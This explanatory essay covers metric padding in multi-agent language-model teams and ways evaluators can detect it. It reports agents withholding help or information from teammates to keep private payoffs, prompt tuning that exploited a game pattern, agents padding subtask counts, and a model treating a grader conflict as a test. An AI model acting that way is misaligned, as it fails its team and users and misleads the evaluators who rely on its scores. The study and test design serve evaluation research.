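Instructions can put pressure on a model without any further training. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a game for two agents. An agent can answer an easy question of its own, which earns it 0.35. Or it can pay a cost *k* to find out which of its partner's options is unsafe and post a warning. In one experiment Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team succeeded if the agent helped and failed if it didn't. Success was worth 1 in total, and the agent received a share α of it. Helping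 therefore changed the agent's own payoff by

α − 0.35 − *k*.

With an equal share (α = 0.5) and 0.2 deducted for helping, an agent loses 0.05 by helping, although the two agents together gain 0.45. If it keeps its own 0.35 instead, its individual metric is higher but the team fails, which fits the definition of padding used for athletes.

Three models switched to helping very close to the point where it began to pay.

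| Model | Helped when it lost 0.05 | Helped when it broke even | Helped when it gained 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

Claude Fable 5 understood the payoffs perfectly but still helped in 98 percent of the decisions where helping left it worse off. Opus did so in 46 percent, so it was less strictly selfish than the table suggests. In some of their written explanations, the models acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first.

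This is the clearest evidence that a stated individual payoff can make language-model agents hurt their team. But the agents were explicitly given a private objective, and the ones that refused to help were following it. An agent that is told to make the team succeed but knows its messages are being counted may behave differently.

### Choosing agents and tuning teams

A metric can also matter because it determines which agents stay. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives the example of a customer who hands the next job to whichever instance of a model completed the last one. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) proves, in a two-agent, two-date model, that the prospect of being kept on can motivate effort even if current performance earns nothing. This result requires agents that look ahead and value being kept.

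Selection can favor padding even if no one plans it. If an evaluator writes ten prompts for a testing agent and keeps the one that yields the most reports, the winner may well be a prompt that leads the agent to split every report into five. The model is the same under all ten prompts and needs no information about the comparison.

The evaluator could instead select agents for cooperation. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) relates the performance of teams to how their models play cooperation games. In one such game, each of four players can keep its money or put it in a common pool, which is doubled and divided equally among them. A player who contributes one unit gets back only half a unit, while the group gets two. But developers who know that such a game decides which model is selected can tune their models to it too.

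Developers have plenty of reason to tune their agents for benchmarks, because they benefit from a high rank even though the agents gain nothing from it. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) models two laboratories that compete on a benchmark, where the leader gets a disproportionate share of the attention, traffic and contracts.

Malenfant's game shows how tuning can go wrong even when the score mostly rewards the team. An automatic method rewrote the prompts for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 until its team success rose from 22 to 100 percent, while the share of decisions in which an agent paid for information fell from 51 to 0.3 percent. The agents no longer needed the information because the unsafe option in this version of the game always looked best, and the new prompts relied on this pattern. Success fell to 12.5 percent when Malenfant broke the pattern and to zero when he reversed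 it.

### Ten copies that didn't share

A team can do badly even when its agents have nothing to gain from hurting it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of one model play a 20-round game. Each agent needed pieces of information that others held, and an agent lost nothing by sending a piece. The researchers instructed every agent to cooperate and maximize the group's revenue.

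Yadav and colleagues then had a program handle half of the exchange. It either sent all the useful requests, so the agents only had to answer, or answered every request, so the agents only had to ask and submit their work. The table shows completed tasks as a share of what perfect play would achieve.

| Model | Agents do everything | Program makes requests | Program answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
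| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

For the last three models, Yadav and colleagues conclude that the agents withheld information or sent it late. Private notes from weak performers support this, since they often described withholding as a deliberate choice. But o3-mini answered 95 percent of the requests it received when the agents did everything, and its teams did much worse when the program made the requests, so its 17 percent isn't a clean measure of unwillingness to share. The large number of automatic requests may have confused it.

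None of this was padding, because withholding information didn't raise the sender's own revenue. A poor team result is therefore evidence of padding only if the agents do better when the metric doesn't count. Paying senders a small bonus for each truthful answer improved the results of models that had withheld information, so an individual metric can also help a team. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may share more readily.

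### What evaluators can do that leagues can't

Evaluators can rerun a task from a saved point, but even hundreds of reruns may be weaker evidence than they seem. Running 20 tasks 20 times each produces 400 runs, which show a lot about those 20 tasks but much less about others.

Unlike basketball players, the agents may also be copies of one model. Differences between their scores then reflect their roles, their instructions or luck, not talent. But if training rewards each copy's actions according to that copy's own score, it will still reinforce taking easy work from another copy, even though their average score stays the same.

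Agents can also change much faster than athletes. Closers took decades to become one-inning pitchers, but a model can learn to exploit a metric within a single training run. A metric that tracked the team result well at the start may barely track it by the end, so evaluators need to repeat their tests during training.

### Tell some agents what counts

The simplest test is to tell some agents which metric counts and withhold it from others. In an invented example, an evaluator runs a team of coding agents 800 times and lets chance decide which 400 runs get an extra line in the instructions. The line tells each agent that its score is the number of subtasks it completes. The team succeeds in 62 percent of the runs without the line and 55 percent of those with it. The standard error of this gap is

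√(0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 400) ≈ 0.035.

The gap is 7 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 0 to 14, so the metric may have done serious harm or almost none. Even if the true gap is exactly 7 points, a test of this size will rule out zero only about half the time. The evaluator would need about 770 runs per condition to rule out zero 80 percent of the time.

To show padding, the success rate should fall and the agents' subtask counts should rise. If only the success rate falls, the extra line may just have distracted the agents. A third group of runs could get a line of the same length telling the agents that only the team's success matters.

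The comparison misses padding that has become a habit. An agent that learned in training to split its work into tiny subtasks will do so whether or not the instructions mention a count, so the comparison will show no difference. The agents may also recognize the extra line as a test. Højmark and colleagues describe how GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer. Their method, which trains opposite beliefs into two copies of a model, is meant to avoid this. An evaluator who can train the agents could use it to teach them different beliefs about which metric counts.

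### Move the threshold

If an agent must complete at least 10 subtasks to avoid being replaced, its totals may bunch at 10. Randomly varying the threshold across runs is a better test than looking for bunching at one fixed number. Suppose 60 of 400 runs end with exactly 10 subtasks when the threshold is 10, but only 35 of 400 do when it is 13. The difference is unlikely to be chance, and since only the threshold differs, it is the probable cause.

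Runs could also pile up at ten subtasks because agents stop working there, much as hitters stop batting at .300. To separate stopping from padding, the evaluator can save runs in which an agent has just finished its ninth subtask and continue each one twice, once with a threshold of 10 and once with a threshold of 13. If the agent splits its next piece of work in two only when the threshold is 10, where one more subtask is enough, it is probably padding.

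Numbers in the instructions can also cause bunching unrelated to incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), six agents have ten rounds to put 120 units into a shared pool, and each may give 0, 2 or 4 units a round. An equal split is exactly 2 units per agent per round, so an agent that only does the division looks cooperative. A better sign is whether it stops giving once the target is safe, since further contributions are wasted. If all six gave 4 every round, they would meet the target but have nothing left.

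This test can't detect padding when the metric has no threshold, such as a plain count of messages, or when agents don't know their own totals. Bunching alone also doesn't show that the team lost anything.

### Charge a cost to the team

The NBA's 2025 rule on heaves moved a missed shot from the player's record to the team's, and an evaluator can do the same with a deduction that discourages an agent from helping. In Malenfant's game, suppose the agent's share of success is 0.40 and 0.10 is deducted for information. If the deduction comes from the agent's payoff, helping lowers that payoff by 0.05. If it goes on the team's record instead, helping raises the agent's payoff by 0.05. The two agents together gain 0.55 either way. The earlier results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol would go from almost never helping to almost always helping, while Fable 5 would hardly change.

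Malenfant varied the size of the cost, which changes what helping is worth to both the team and the agent. Moving the cost is a cleaner test of the metric because it changes only the agent's incentive. However, the agent has to be told about the new rule or trained under it. Otherwise it will behave as before, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the old cost hadn't mattered.

Removing a penalty can also create a new problem. If test runs no longer count against a coding agent's metric, the agent may run the same test twenty times. The evaluator should therefore include the total cost of test runs in the team result. This method also cannot detect padding that doesn't involve the removed penalty.

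### Replace the acts

An evaluator who suspects that certain actions are padding can replace them and rerun the rest of the task. Suppose a testing agent posts 14 short reports, and the evaluator uses a program to merge them into one report with the same content. If the team succeeds just as often with the merged report, splitting it raised the agent's message count by 13 without helping the team. Merging the reports also avoids the confusion that replacing them with blank messages might cause.

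It is hard to show that runs succeed just as often whether or not the tester splits its reports. With 400 runs of each kind and a success rate of about 80 percent, the margin of error on the difference is between five and six points, so splitting the reports could noticeably help or hurt without showing up in the comparison. The comparison also doesn't show why the tester split them. It may have done so from habit, with no metric involved. If it splits reports more often after learning that messages count toward the metric, the metric is a much more likely cause.

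Replacement can also make a useful act look like padding if the act matters only in rare cases. If a tester checks for a bug that appears in one run out of a hundred, removing the check can lower the success rate by at most one percentage point, which is almost certainly too small to detect in 400 reruns. The evaluator can instead plant the bug and compare runs with and without the check. Similarly, Malenfant's training method, CREDIT, replays the game with and without the request for information, in worlds that look the same to the agent but hide different dangers. It gives credit for what the information changed rather than for how often the agent asked.
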